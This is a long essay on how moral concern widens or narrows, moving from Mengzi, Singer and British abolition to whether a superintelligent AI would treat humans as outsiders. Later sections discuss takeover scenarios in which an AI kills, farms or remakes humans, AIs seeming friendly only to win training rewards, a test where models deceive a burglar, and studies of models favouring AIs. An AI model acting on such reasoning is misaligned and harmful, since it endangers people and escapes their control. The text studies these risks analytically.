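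Mengzi, a follower of Confucius who lived in the fourth century BC, defended graded love, which is strongest for one's family and weaker for others. A Mohist named Yi Zhi told him that people should care for everyone equally but begin with their parents. Mengzi asked whether Yi Zhi believed that a man loves his neighbour's baby as much as his brother's. Mengzi thought that love begins in the family and that people learn to extend it to others, so someone who respects the elders in his own family can come to respect those in other families.

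Mengzi thought that concern extends beyond the family. He said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, even if the child were a stranger's. He also knew how much pity depends on what people see. When a king spared a trembling ox on its way to sacrifice and ordered a sheep to replace it, Mengzi remarked that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. He told the king that if his kindness could reach an ox, it could reach his own subjects. Hume also noticed that pity depends on sight, but Mengzi treated this as a starting point for moral education.

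Many modern philosophers agree that special duties are part of good character. Bernard Williams considered a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits this in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". Samuel Scheffler argues that part of valuing a friendship is seeing the friend's needs as a special reason to act, rather than giving them the same weight as a stranger's. John Rawls made a more political argument, that people who cooperate under fair institutions owe one another duties they don't owe to foreigners.

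A universalist can accept some of this, since children probably do better if each has parents who put them first than if every adult looks after all children equally. But a universalist sees special duties as a way of dividing up the work of caring for everyone, and the division leaves out any orphan or refugee whom nobody has the job of protecting. Scheffler also takes seriously the complaint that special duties can increase inequality. If rich people owe more to their rich friends and relatives, those who already have the most also have the strongest claims to help. Defenders of communal morality have to show that loyalty to one's own group still leaves enough for outsiders.

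Loyalty of this kind doesn't require harming outsiders. Someone who scores 20 in Cappelen's survey still gives a stranger $200 out of $1,000, and even someone who scores 0 has taken nothing from anyone. A mother may feed her own child before her neighbour's, but she may not steal the neighbour's food. People are tempted to harm outsiders when their own side can gain only at someone else's expense, as in one of Halevy's games. Mengzi, who lived in an age of wars over land, condemned them and said that the sages would not have killed one innocent person to gain the whole empire.

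## Has moral concern widened over time, and does reasoning widen it?

Mengzi thought that people learn to extend to others the love they first feel for their family. Peter Singer (1981) gives argument a larger role. He claims in *The Expanding Circle* that once people have to defend their conduct to one another, the need to be consistent leads them to extend their concern beyond their family and tribe, and eventually beyond their species.

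### Singer's escalator

Singer imagines someone who takes nuts that other members of her tribe have gathered but lets nobody take hers. When the others ask why the two cases differ, she needs a reason the whole group could accept, so she can't just say that she gains from one and loses from the other. If she is a great warrior, she might say that great warriors deserve more nuts. But that reason also commits her to giving the same share to any equally good warrior, and to accepting less when her own skill declines.

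The full argument has five steps:

1. People who live together have to justify their conduct to each other.
2. "It benefits me" justifies nothing to anyone else, so a justification must be impartial between members of the group.
3. From an impartial point of view, one member's interests matter no more than another's similar interests.
4. The same is true between groups. Someone who rejects "it benefits me" as a justification can't consistently accept "it benefits my society".
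5. It is also true between species, so the similar interests of every being that can feel pleasure or pain count equally.

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who gets on intending to go only a few metres may find it hard to get off before the top. One of his examples is French inheritance law. France confiscated the property of foreigners who died there until 1790, when its revolutionary assembly ended the practice in the name of human brotherhood. Napoleon's code soon limited this protection to foreigners whose own countries treated the French equally well, but France dropped that condition in 1819.

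The third step is the weak point, because a rule can be impartial without giving everyone's interests equal weight. "Everyone may put their own family first" is impartial, and Singer accepts that moral systems everywhere have rules like it. But "every nation may put itself first" is equally consistent. People who believe it contradict themselves only if they object when foreigners put their own nations first. Many participants in Caviola's research took the same view of species, that each may put itself first.

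The fifth step has another problem. The woman with the nuts owes her neighbours an explanation because they can demand one, which a hen can't do. Singer answers that impartial reasoning develops its own logic, regardless of who asks for an explanation. Some people may reason this way, but a person can be consistent without doing so.

Singer later conceded much of this in an afterword to the 2011 edition, where he wrote that he no longer thought his original argument succeeded. The fact that a person's interests are one set among many doesn't prove the moral claim that they are no more important than other people's. He turned instead to the idea that some moral claims are objectively true and that people can recognize them by reflection, though he admitted that someone might recognize such a truth and still not act on it.

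Appeals to consistency have more force with people who already accept a broad principle but make an exception to it. Singer cites Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of American race relations, which described white Americans' discomfort when public debate exposed the conflict between their general ideals and their treatment of Black people. People can relieve such discomfort by changing their conduct, but they can also stop thinking about the subject or adopt a convenient belief, as the Australian students seem to have done when they rated a cow's mind lower before eating beef.

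### Pinker's history

The psychologist Steven Pinker borrowed Singer's escalator for *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that violence has declined over the centuries. Homicide rates in Western Europe fell tenfold to fiftyfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century. Governments gave up judicial torture and legal slavery, and later movements won rights for racial minorities, women and gay people. Pinker proposes five causes:

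- States punish private violence.
- Trade makes other people more valuable alive than dead.
- Women have gained influence.
- Literacy, travel and fiction help people imagine the lives of strangers.
- People have become better at abstract reasoning, as rising IQ scores suggest.

Some of these causes could reduce violence without widening anyone's concern. A man who doesn't stab his neighbour because he fears being hanged may care about no more people than his grandfather did. The evidence on war is weaker still. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace between states since 1945 would have to last at least another century before researchers could distinguish it from chance. The end of the slave trade is a better test of Pinker's theory, because a powerful country gave up a profitable business that harmed outsiders.

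### Why Britain turned against the slave trade

British ships carried 52% of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar. Yet Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's colonies, and Britain spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost Britain 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

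| Cost to Britain | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

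These items add up to 1.95%. The total of 1.78% would be right if the lost exports to West Africa were already part of another item. Either way, most of the cost is income Britain might have earned by continuing to trade in slaves, so the estimate depends on a guess about what would have happened. The first two items, the money Britain actually paid out, come to only 0.14%, less than the 0.23% that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. The compensation went to the slave owners, and the people they had enslaved got nothing.

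Another estimate avoids some of that guesswork. History Reclaimed's *Britain Slavery and anti slavery* (2021), a one-sided defence of Britain's record, cites the historian David Eltis's calculation that Britain spent almost as much on suppressing the slave trade from 1816 to 1862 as it had earned in profits from it over an equally long period before 1807. The results were modest for a long time. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols used over 14% of the navy's fleet at their peak and freed about 150,000 people, but the trade fell sharply only after Brazil passed a law against it in 1850. Brazil did so under British pressure.

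The campaigners appealed to both pity and principle. They sold medallions showing a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", and printed a diagram of captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*. In 1789, a group of 769 cutlers in Sheffield asked Parliament to end the slave trade, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1791–92, the campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the adult male population.

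But Kaufmann and Pape argue that concern for Africans was not the main reason the most committed supporters accepted such large sacrifices. Most were Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Methodists and Baptists who worshipped outside the Church of England. They saw slavery as part of the same corruption that let aristocrats and bishops oppress them at home, and feared that God would punish England for it. Many saw Britain's loss of its American colonies in 1783 as the start of that punishment.

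Most Britons had believed for decades that slavery violated a universal right to liberty, but there was no significant campaign against the slave trade or colonial slavery until the 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown similarly discusses people who were horrified to learn about the slave trade but did nothing to stop it.

The campaign also needed luck in Parliament. Conservative leaders found it safer to give way on the slave trade than on demands to let more people vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about a fifth of voters and often held the balance between the two main parties. Enslaved people put pressure on Britain too, most of all through a large rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32.

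The timing of abolition doesn't fit the main economic explanation for it. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism, but sugar production reached a record in 1805, and Britain's share was rising. In the 35 years after abolition, production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while competitors who still used slaves increased theirs by more than 210%. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, also concludes that people ended the trade deliberately because they had come to see it as wrong.

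Economic interests affected how easily the campaign could win. The planters and slave merchants had only about 20 to 36 firm supporters in the House of Commons before 1807, and abolitionist leaders usually played down the costs of each step. Still, the moral explanation is much stronger than Williams's economic one. The campaign's history supports Singer's claim that people can come to accept a principle that covers strangers, though many people acted on it only when they also feared for their own country.

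### Genocide, farming and forgotten spirits

Germany was one of the best-educated countries in the world when it murdered Europe's Jews. Of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the killing, eight had doctorates. Pinker can reply that Nazi ideology rejected Enlightenment ideals, and that a terrible decade doesn't disprove a trend over centuries. But the officials at Wannsee reasoned competently about how to organize deportations, and if we count thinking as reasoning only when it leads to universal concern, no atrocity could be evidence against the theory that reasoning widens moral concern.

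Farming is a more lasting exception. People confine and kill more animals than they used to, and the FAO's count of land animals slaughtered each year has risen more than eightfold since 1961, much faster than the human population. Over the same period, governments passed animal welfare laws, philosophers debated speciesism, and the number of people who say that animals matter may have grown.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that some beings have dropped out of moral concern. Many societies believed they had duties to dead ancestors, spirits and sacred places, but most people in modern Western countries recognize few such duties. One reply is that people's beliefs about the facts changed. Someone who no longer thinks her dead grandfather can go hungry has no reason to leave him food, however much she loved him.

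This reply works less well for sacred places, because people still believe that mountains and rivers exist. Singer leaves them out because they can't feel, and says that imagining oneself as a mountain "yields a perfect blank". Many Māori disagree about the Whanganui River, which they regard as an ancestor, and New Zealand made it a legal person in 2017. A historian who counts only beings that can feel will find more widening than one who also counts rivers and ancestors. There is good evidence that more people now have legal protection from slavery, but not that moral concern has widened in every direction.

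### Safety or reason

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a different explanation in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They compare people to water fleas, some of which grow protective armour only when they detect predators in the water. In their view, people tend to develop a narrow, suspicious morality when they see signs of hostile outsiders, infectious disease or scarcity. When these dangers recede, people can more safely extend their concern to others. Because people respond more to the signs than to the real danger, a politician can narrow their concern even in a safe country by describing immigrants as criminals or carriers of disease.

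Buchanan and Powell think that reasoning helps people criticize and improve their moral rules, but only under favourable conditions. Singer accepts that outside forces can crush moral progress, but he expects reasoning to widen concern if nothing interferes. Buchanan and Powell expect concern to shrink when threats return, even if people reason as well as before. Germany fits their account better. Between 1928 and 1933 its economy collapsed and the Nazis told Germans that Jews were to blame, but Germans didn't become less intelligent.

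Other evidence for their view is mixed. Moral circles tend to be smaller in countries where people think society is breaking down. But Cappelen's team found slightly less universalism in richer countries, and the Nyangatom who lived near hostile neighbours were hardly more parochial than those who lived far away. Growing wealth has also made meat easier to afford.

British abolition only partly fits Buchanan and Powell's account. War with France and fear of revolution stalled the campaign after 1793, as they would predict, but Parliament banned the slave trade during the Napoleonic Wars. Fear of divine punishment even made the Dissenters more determined to protect Africans. A threat may therefore widen concern if people believe they will be safer by treating outsiders better.

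### Changing what students eat

Experiments can isolate the effect of an argument better than historical evidence, which can't separate it from everything else happening at the time. Experiments on eating meat have measured what people actually bought. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied 1,143 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Some read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The others did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable effect on purchases, while his two co-authors expected the students who read about meat to buy less of it.

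The researchers obtained food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. However, the researchers could assign students only roughly at random, all the teachers in the meat group were vegetarians, and many of the students had watched at least part of an optional film with footage from factory farms.

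*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) therefore used mostly non-vegetarian teachers and showed the film to only half the classes. The table shows the share of all purchases, including snacks and drinks, that contained meat.

| Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study: meat ethics | 28% | 25% |
| First study: charity | 28% | 29% |
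| Second study: article, discussion and film | 30% | 21% |
| Second study: article and discussion only | 30% | 25% |
| Second study: not in these courses | 31% | 30% |

Students with non-vegetarian teachers cut back about as much as the others. The drop without the film was barely statistically significant, and not significant among purchases of at least $4.99. The second study also had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the classes, and its comparison group was not randomly assigned. An argument can probably reduce meat purchases without graphic footage, but the evidence is weak.

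In both studies, many students bought somewhat less meat for at least several weeks, but hardly any clearly became vegetarian. In the first study, students who agreed more strongly that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical bought only slightly less meat (*r* = −0.13). In a related experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues, a talk about the climate and health effects of meat also reduced purchases, though students may have been thinking of their own health. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that this effect had mostly gone by the end of the year, but Jalil's team later reported a reduction that lasted three years.

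Arguments on behalf of distant people have had mixed results. Students who read Singer's case for giving money to the poor instead of buying luxuries were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries (*d* = 0.25). They may have resented the argument, or realized how demanding it was. Singer and Matthew Lindauer later won a contest for the most persuasive argument for charity, with an entry that made people donate more of a possible bonus. But they asked readers to think about their own child going blind, so the argument appealed to feeling as well as consistency.

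### Would more intelligence be enough?

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors were no better than other professors on behaviour such as giving to charity, donating blood and answering students' emails. This is evidence against the idea that reflection widens concern by itself. Philosophers were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

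Other comparisons are evidence against a general effect of intelligence or education. College graduates are more universalist than non-graduates in rich Western countries but less universalist in poorer ones. Adults reason better than young children, yet they prioritise humans over animals more strongly. Caviola and Capraro found that people favoured humans over animals more when asked to deliberate than when asked to think emotionally.

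Singer himself agrees with Hume that reason alone can't move anyone to act. He thinks people's dislike of inconsistency can supply the motive, and the students who bought less meat may be an example. But this dislike seems fairly weak, and it can widen concern only if a person already accepts a principle that covers outsiders. Abolitionists, for example, could appeal to a right to liberty that most Britons said belonged to everyone. Someone who believes each group should put its own members first can reason consistently all his life without giving up that belief, and greater intelligence would make him better at acting on it.

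## What follows if an AI had human-like empathy but humans were not its ingroup?

A machine might also be very intelligent and still favour its own side. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to stop such systems from doing serious harm, hope that an AI with empathy would treat people well even if they could no longer control it. But most of the people who sailed on slave ships presumably had empathy too. The worry amounts to an argument with four premises:

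1. An AI acquires empathy that works the way human empathy does.
2. The reach of that empathy depends on who resembles the AI, who is on its side and whom it needs.
3. The AI counts other AIs, or only itself, as its own group.
4. The AI has the power to harm humans and something to gain by it.

If all four are true, the AI would probably show humans about as much restraint as humans show outsiders or livestock. That range is wide, since most people would never rob a foreigner but do eat chicken. Nobody has built an AI powerful enough to test the argument, so the dispute is largely about where motives come from.

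### Would an AI acquire empathy?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt work on AI that is smarter than people, reject the premise that an AI would have human-like empathy, and they expect the outcome without it to be worse. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they guess that empathy began as a shortcut for predicting other people. Early humans had to tell allies from traitors, and each could use his own brain as a model of everyone else's. But imagining themselves as someone else also stirred up their own feelings, which is why people wince when a rock lands on another person's toe.

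An AI can't take this shortcut, because it doesn't start out with a human brain or body. Developers train it by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time to improve the system's answers. It has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself, which would give it cognitive empathy without any of the feeling. Yudkowsky and Soares add that universal kindness also owed a lot to accidents of culture, such as the Christian belief that God made everyone. They would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings like us, and they think an AI is less likely to care than an alien.

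The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy comes almost free with a brain like ours:

1. The brain gets only a few kinds of direct reward or punishment, such as pain or the taste of food.
2. It also learns a detailed model of the world, in which similar situations have similar representations.
3. It can't try out every situation, so it learns to predict how good or bad a new one will be from its resemblance to familiar ones.
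4. "I have cut my hand" resembles "she has cut her hand", so the bad prediction spills over from one to the other.

An AI that learned to predict rewards in this way might dislike human pain even if its designers had rewarded it only for looking after itself.

Steven Byrnes, who studies what AI safety researchers can learn from the brain's motives, replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the spillover would not last. A child who loves tofu may reach eagerly for her first piece of feta because the two look alike, but after one bite she judges feta by its own taste. She should learn just as quickly that another child's cut hand doesn't hurt her.

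The learning formula that Hein's team used gives a rough idea of how quickly the expectation of pain would fade. Suppose a child sees someone else's cut hand and expects pain, scored as −10, but feels none. If she corrects 30% of her error each time, her expectation shrinks to −7 after one such sight and to about −0.3 after ten. Since adults still wince at other people's injuries, Byrnes concludes that evolution must have added a mechanism that maintains the reaction. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he describes a circuit deep in the brain that makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's suffering unpleasant. An AI would lack this circuit unless someone built an equivalent.

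Heyes, in *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), doubts that the ability to catch another's feelings is innate. She argues that people learn it through social interaction, and that new experiences can redirect or break it. An AI might then learn it too, but only if it had feelings of its own to match with people's.

Byrnes seems right that spillover alone is not enough. Millidge himself agreed, in a discussion of his essay, that an AI's rewards and training data would determine which social behaviours it developed.

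Today's large language models may pick up human morality whether or not they feel anything, because they first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing and developers then train them to be helpful and harmless. Byrnes agrees that imitating people is the main reason current models behave as well as they do. But he expects imitation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for success. One reader replied that a world ruled by something with the morals of Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, would be better than one ruled by a randomly selected person.

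Human writing includes both Sepúlveda's case for war and Las Casas's reply, so a model can learn very different norms from it. But an AI that learned a firm norm against harming people might keep it without empathy, much as the Moriori kept Nunuku's law. The first premise would then be false, and people would be safer than the argument suggests.

### Would humans be outsiders?

On Millidge's theory, an AI with human-like empathy would feel more for humans the more its representation of them resembled its representation of itself. He sees grounds for hope because an AI would learn mostly from human text and work on goals that people gave it, but also for worry because it would run in data centres, have no human body and be easy to copy.

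People can also shut off feeling for those who are very like them. Millidge describes a study that recorded the brain activity of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Both groups initially responded to suffering on either side, but their response to the other side's suffering then weakened. Byrnes thinks the brain's circuit has a setting for friend or enemy, and that switching it to "enemy" makes the other person's suffering feel good. He also thinks, like Zaki, that people avoid sympathy because it is unpleasant. Engineers who copied human sympathy faithfully would copy these habits too.

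It is much less certain that an AI would see humans as outsiders. AIs learn language from human writing and are trained to be useful to people, whereas tribes and conquerors were not shaped this way by the people they saw as outsiders. Dogs may be a closer parallel, because people have bred them for thousands of years to live and work with humans, and many become strongly attached to their owners. But dogs never became more powerful than their breeders. A powerful AI might also have learned only to seem friendly, since that could earn the same rewards in training as being friendly.

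An AI's allies could change as well. AI systems now need people to supply electricity, make computer chips and repair machines. If robots took over that work, AI systems would no longer depend on people, just as the Māori stopped depending on the Moriori who had nursed them. People might also make an enemy of an AI by trying to shut it down.

An AI could learn from human morality that each species is allowed to put its own kind first. If it also saw itself as a different kind of being, it would have a reason to favour AIs over humans. Researchers have begun to test whether current models do this, but a single powerful AI might have no group loyalties.

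### Soares and Christiano on slight kindness

In "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", a 2023 essay, Soares argues that intelligence alone won't make an AI care about other beings. He illustrates this with a parable, which he and Yudkowsky reprint in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* In the parable, an AI burns all life on Earth for fuel, destroys young alien civilizations, and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches.

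Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed that such care isn't guaranteed but thought Soares was too confident that an AI would have none. People care at least a little about what powerless beings want. They kill cows for something they value, but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Christiano thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources to protect the preferences of weak beings. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, and no one designed them to be kind. People would train an AI to imitate humans and to seem kind, so he sees no good reason to be confident that it would be a million times less kind than humans.

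A millionth of human kindness in this sense is a trillionth of an AI's resources. For comparison, Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) describes how a very advanced AI might surround the Sun with solar collectors to capture all its light. Leaving a gap for Earth would lose the AI about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. The table compares possible shares of the Sun's output with what Earth receives now, and with the 800 billion watts that 8 billion human bodies use, at 100 watts each.

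| Share set aside for humans | Compared with Earth's sunlight | Compared with what human bodies use |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | about 2,200 times as much | about 480 million times as much |
| One billionth | about 2.2 times as much | about 480,000 times as much |
| One trillionth | about 0.2% | about 480 times as much |

A billionth of the Sun's output would therefore cover all the sunlight Earth receives, while a trillionth could only keep everyone alive in efficient artificial habitats. If the AI controlled 100 billion stars like the Sun, a trillionth of their output would be over 200 million times what Earth receives. But the AI would probably have to decide what to do with Earth long before it controlled that many stars.

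Yudkowsky compares asking an AI for Earth's share to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can afford it but doesn't want to hand it over. This is a good reply to people who think an AI would leave Earth alone just because space is big. It doesn't refute Christiano's claim that the AI might have a slight wish to help.

A slight wish doesn't always lead to a small gift, however. In Böhm and colleagues' formula, where someone gives an outsider's gains a fixed weight γ, an AI with a γ of one billionth would spend a unit of energy on humans only if they gained over a billion times as much as the AI lost. Otherwise it would give them nothing. The result is different if each extra unit matters less than the one before. Suppose the AI's satisfaction is

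*(1 − k) ln A + k ln H*

where *A* is what it spends on its other goals, *H* is what it spends on humans, and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly. The AI then does best by giving humans exactly the share *k*, so a *k* of one billionth would be enough to keep the Sun shining on Earth. Christiano's argument needs an AI whose preferences are more like this.

Competition between AIs might also erode slight kindness, because systems that use no resources on humans have more left for growth. The disadvantage is trivial if kindness takes very little: an AI that gave up a billionth of its resources in each of a million rounds of growth would end up about 0.1% behind. But kindness would take the largest share of an AI's resources at the start, when Earth is most of what it has. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that burning living things for energy could speed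 up the AI's expansion and let it reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range.

Soares's main reply to Christiano was that caring a little about a being may mean wanting to change it. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them in a way that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship. An AI might likewise remake humans into something it found more appealing. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where they were arguing, suspected that an AI with some concern for human-like beings would prefer idealized versions of them to existing people.

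Christiano answered that ordinary people who tried to help another species would notice if it hated their help, and would try something else. Respecting someone's preferences usually includes letting them run their own life. Soares worried that creatures with muddled preferences might agree to each change in a series and still end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. By then he had become slightly more inclined to think that an AI might keep the humans who already exist and warp them instead of killing them.

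Another reader asked why an AI that inherited a trace of human kindness wouldn't also inherit a trace of the human enjoyment of an enemy's suffering. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about humans in ways they would hate, and disputed only the claim that it wouldn't care at all. He also put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because a slightly kind AI might still kill them in a war or by industrializing the planet too fast.

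### Livestock, pets and nature reserves

Human treatment of animals supports Christiano's estimate. Spending on biodiversity in 2019 was about 0.15% of world output, or 1,500 times his millionth, so even if only a small part of it was for the animals' sake, that part was well over a millionth. But people also kill tens of billions of animals a year for meat. An AI could likewise spend generously on human welfare and still do humans far more harm than good.

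An AI would have a reason to farm humans only if they produced something it couldn't get more easily elsewhere. Working horses may be a better comparison than hens. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars replaced them.

Economists sometimes respond to this kind of worry with the theory of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade reduces the stronger country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the weaker country's from 50 to 45. But as he points out, the theory doesn't show that the stronger country gains more from trading than it would from taking the other's land. Europeans in the Americas, for example, often preferred taking land to trading.

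Pets do better than livestock because people love them, but their owners decide where they live and whether they breed. Breeders have also changed them to suit human tastes. English bulldogs have the flat faces that buyers like, and many have trouble breathing as a result. Soares fears that AIs could do something similar to humans.

Animals in nature reserves mostly live as they please. Reserves and other protected areas cover about 17% of the world's land. Humans would need a far smaller share of the solar system from an AI that controlled it. But people tend to protect land they have little other use for. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found in 2009 that most countries' protected areas were disproportionately on high, steep or remote land. Earth might be the most convenient land for an AI that started there.

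People who run reserves also usually aim to preserve a species rather than every animal in it, and an AI with the same aim could achieve it by keeping only a few thousand humans. One participant in the exchange with Soares loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without any chickens. Someone can care about how existing animals live without caring whether there are more of them.

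### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI "maternal instincts". He said the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He doubted people could keep a more intelligent AI submissive. But if it cared about them as a mother cares about her baby, he argued, it wouldn't want to get rid of that instinct, because it wouldn't want them to die.

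If Hinton's proposal worked, the third premise would be false, because the AI would treat humans as close family. He admitted that he didn't know how to do it. Maternal love is also among the most parochial feelings people have. An AI that loved one user or one country as its child might harm everyone else for that child's sake. A mother's care isn't unconditional either. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has described many societies in which mothers sometimes abandoned newborns they couldn't support. People who had an AI for a mother might be safe, but they would no longer be in charge. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

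Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, objects to this kind of devotion on the AI's behalf. His example, from a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro, is Klara, an artificial friend who wants only to serve the girl who owns her. Schwitzgebel thinks that if Klara is conscious and has the same moral standing as a human, her makers have created a slave who can't even want to be free. He argues that such an AI should see itself as our equal and be able to refuse us, or even to rebel if we oppress it badly enough.

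His objection doesn't apply to an AI that isn't a person, but he thinks it could take more than a century to find out which AIs are people. An AI that regarded itself as our equal would have interests that could conflict with ours, so we would still need it to restrain itself.

### Training a model to treat self and other alike

Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio have tried to make a language model represent itself and others more similarly, an approach they call self-other overlap. They give the model pairs of similar prompts, one about the model and one about someone else, and adjust it until its internal activity is more alike for both.

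"Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap" (2024) tests whether a model deceives less after training that makes its internal representations of itself and others more similar. In the test, an imaginary burglar asks the model which room to search, and the model can protect its more valuable possession by sending him to the wrong room. After the training, the rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in one small model, and from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7% in two larger ones.

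These effects are large, but the test measured lying, not concern for anyone. A model that tells a burglar where to find the jewellery may just be treating his question as its own. Byrnes's objection to Millidge also applies. A useful AI has to know the difference between itself and other people, and later training could teach it to value itself and others differently again. The method would have to keep working in situations where treating humans and itself alike left the AI worse off.

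Engineers have also used the resemblance between self and other to help AI systems understand others' goals. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024) designed EMOTE, a method that lets an AI infer what another agent wants by assuming that the agent's goals are analogous to its own. For example, an AI that is attracted to green balls can work out that another agent is attracted to red ones in the same way. This is closer to cognitive empathy, and a system that knows what someone wants may use that knowledge to help or defeat them.

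Developers could instead try to give an AI compassion or firm principles, neither of which requires it to share anyone's pain. This would avoid copying the human habit of escaping sympathy when it becomes unpleasant. But people's compassion is parochial too, and a principle protects only those it covers. Developers would also need some assurance that the AI would keep to its principles once it was powerful enough to ignore its developers.

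### An AI with no favourites

An AI with completely impartial concern could endanger humans in another way. If it accepted Singer's argument that similar interests count equally whatever the species, it would not give humans priority. It might stop people from farming animals, which many would see as moral progress, but it might also conclude that animals would be better off if there were no people.

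Digital minds could make the problem worse. Suppose computers could run conscious minds that were as happy as humans but needed only 10 watts each. The energy one human body uses would then support ten of them. An AI that wanted as much happiness as possible would have a reason to replace us, even if it cared about every human.

Some people in AI have expressed sympathy for a future that doesn't prioritise humans. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a New York Times report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. They also quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) notes that a 2024 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom doesn't limit an aligned AI to preserving parochial human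 values.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they too care about non-human minds. They oppose handing the future to an AI because they think it would probably care about nobody, like the one that made the puppet shows. An impartial AI would at least count human interests, but that might not be enough to protect us. Smith's impartial spectator forbids people to injure one another for gain, but an AI that only added up everyone's interests would have no such rule. It could clear people off the Earth whenever others would benefit more from having the planet.

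## Do current language models favour AI systems over humans?

Researchers can already test part of the third premise, that an AI would count other AIs, or only itself, as its own group. Their experiments record what language models write and choose. If a model gives fewer points to humans than to other AIs, its choices are biased, but they don't show whether it feels any empathy. Models also learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people favouring their own group, so they may reproduce this pattern without identifying with any group themselves.

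### Who "we" are

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models each write about 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified every sentence as positive, neutral or negative. In the pooled results, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of the "We are" sentences would be. Sentences written by people on the web, from collections used to train models, showed a somewhat smaller bias (68% and 69%).

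Training could make the bias larger or smaller. Models trained to follow instructions were generally less biased than basic models, which only continue a text. When Hu's team trained some models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, sentences beginning "They are" had 550% higher odds of being negative, up from 82% before this training. When the team removed positive sentences about "us" and negative ones about "them" from the tweets before training, one model ended up about as biased as it was originally, or less.

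But the "we" in these sentences is usually human. One model wrote "We are a group of talented young people", continuing the text as a human writer might. The experiment shows that models learn to praise "us" and criticize "them", but it provides almost no evidence about whether a model identifies with other AIs.

In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to recommend one of two products, which were really the same product described once by a person and once by a model. In a second experiment, models chose between a human-written and a model-written abstract of the same scientific paper. Human research assistants were given similar choices without knowing who had written each text. The table shows how often the models and the assistants chose the version by GPT-4, a leading model at the time.

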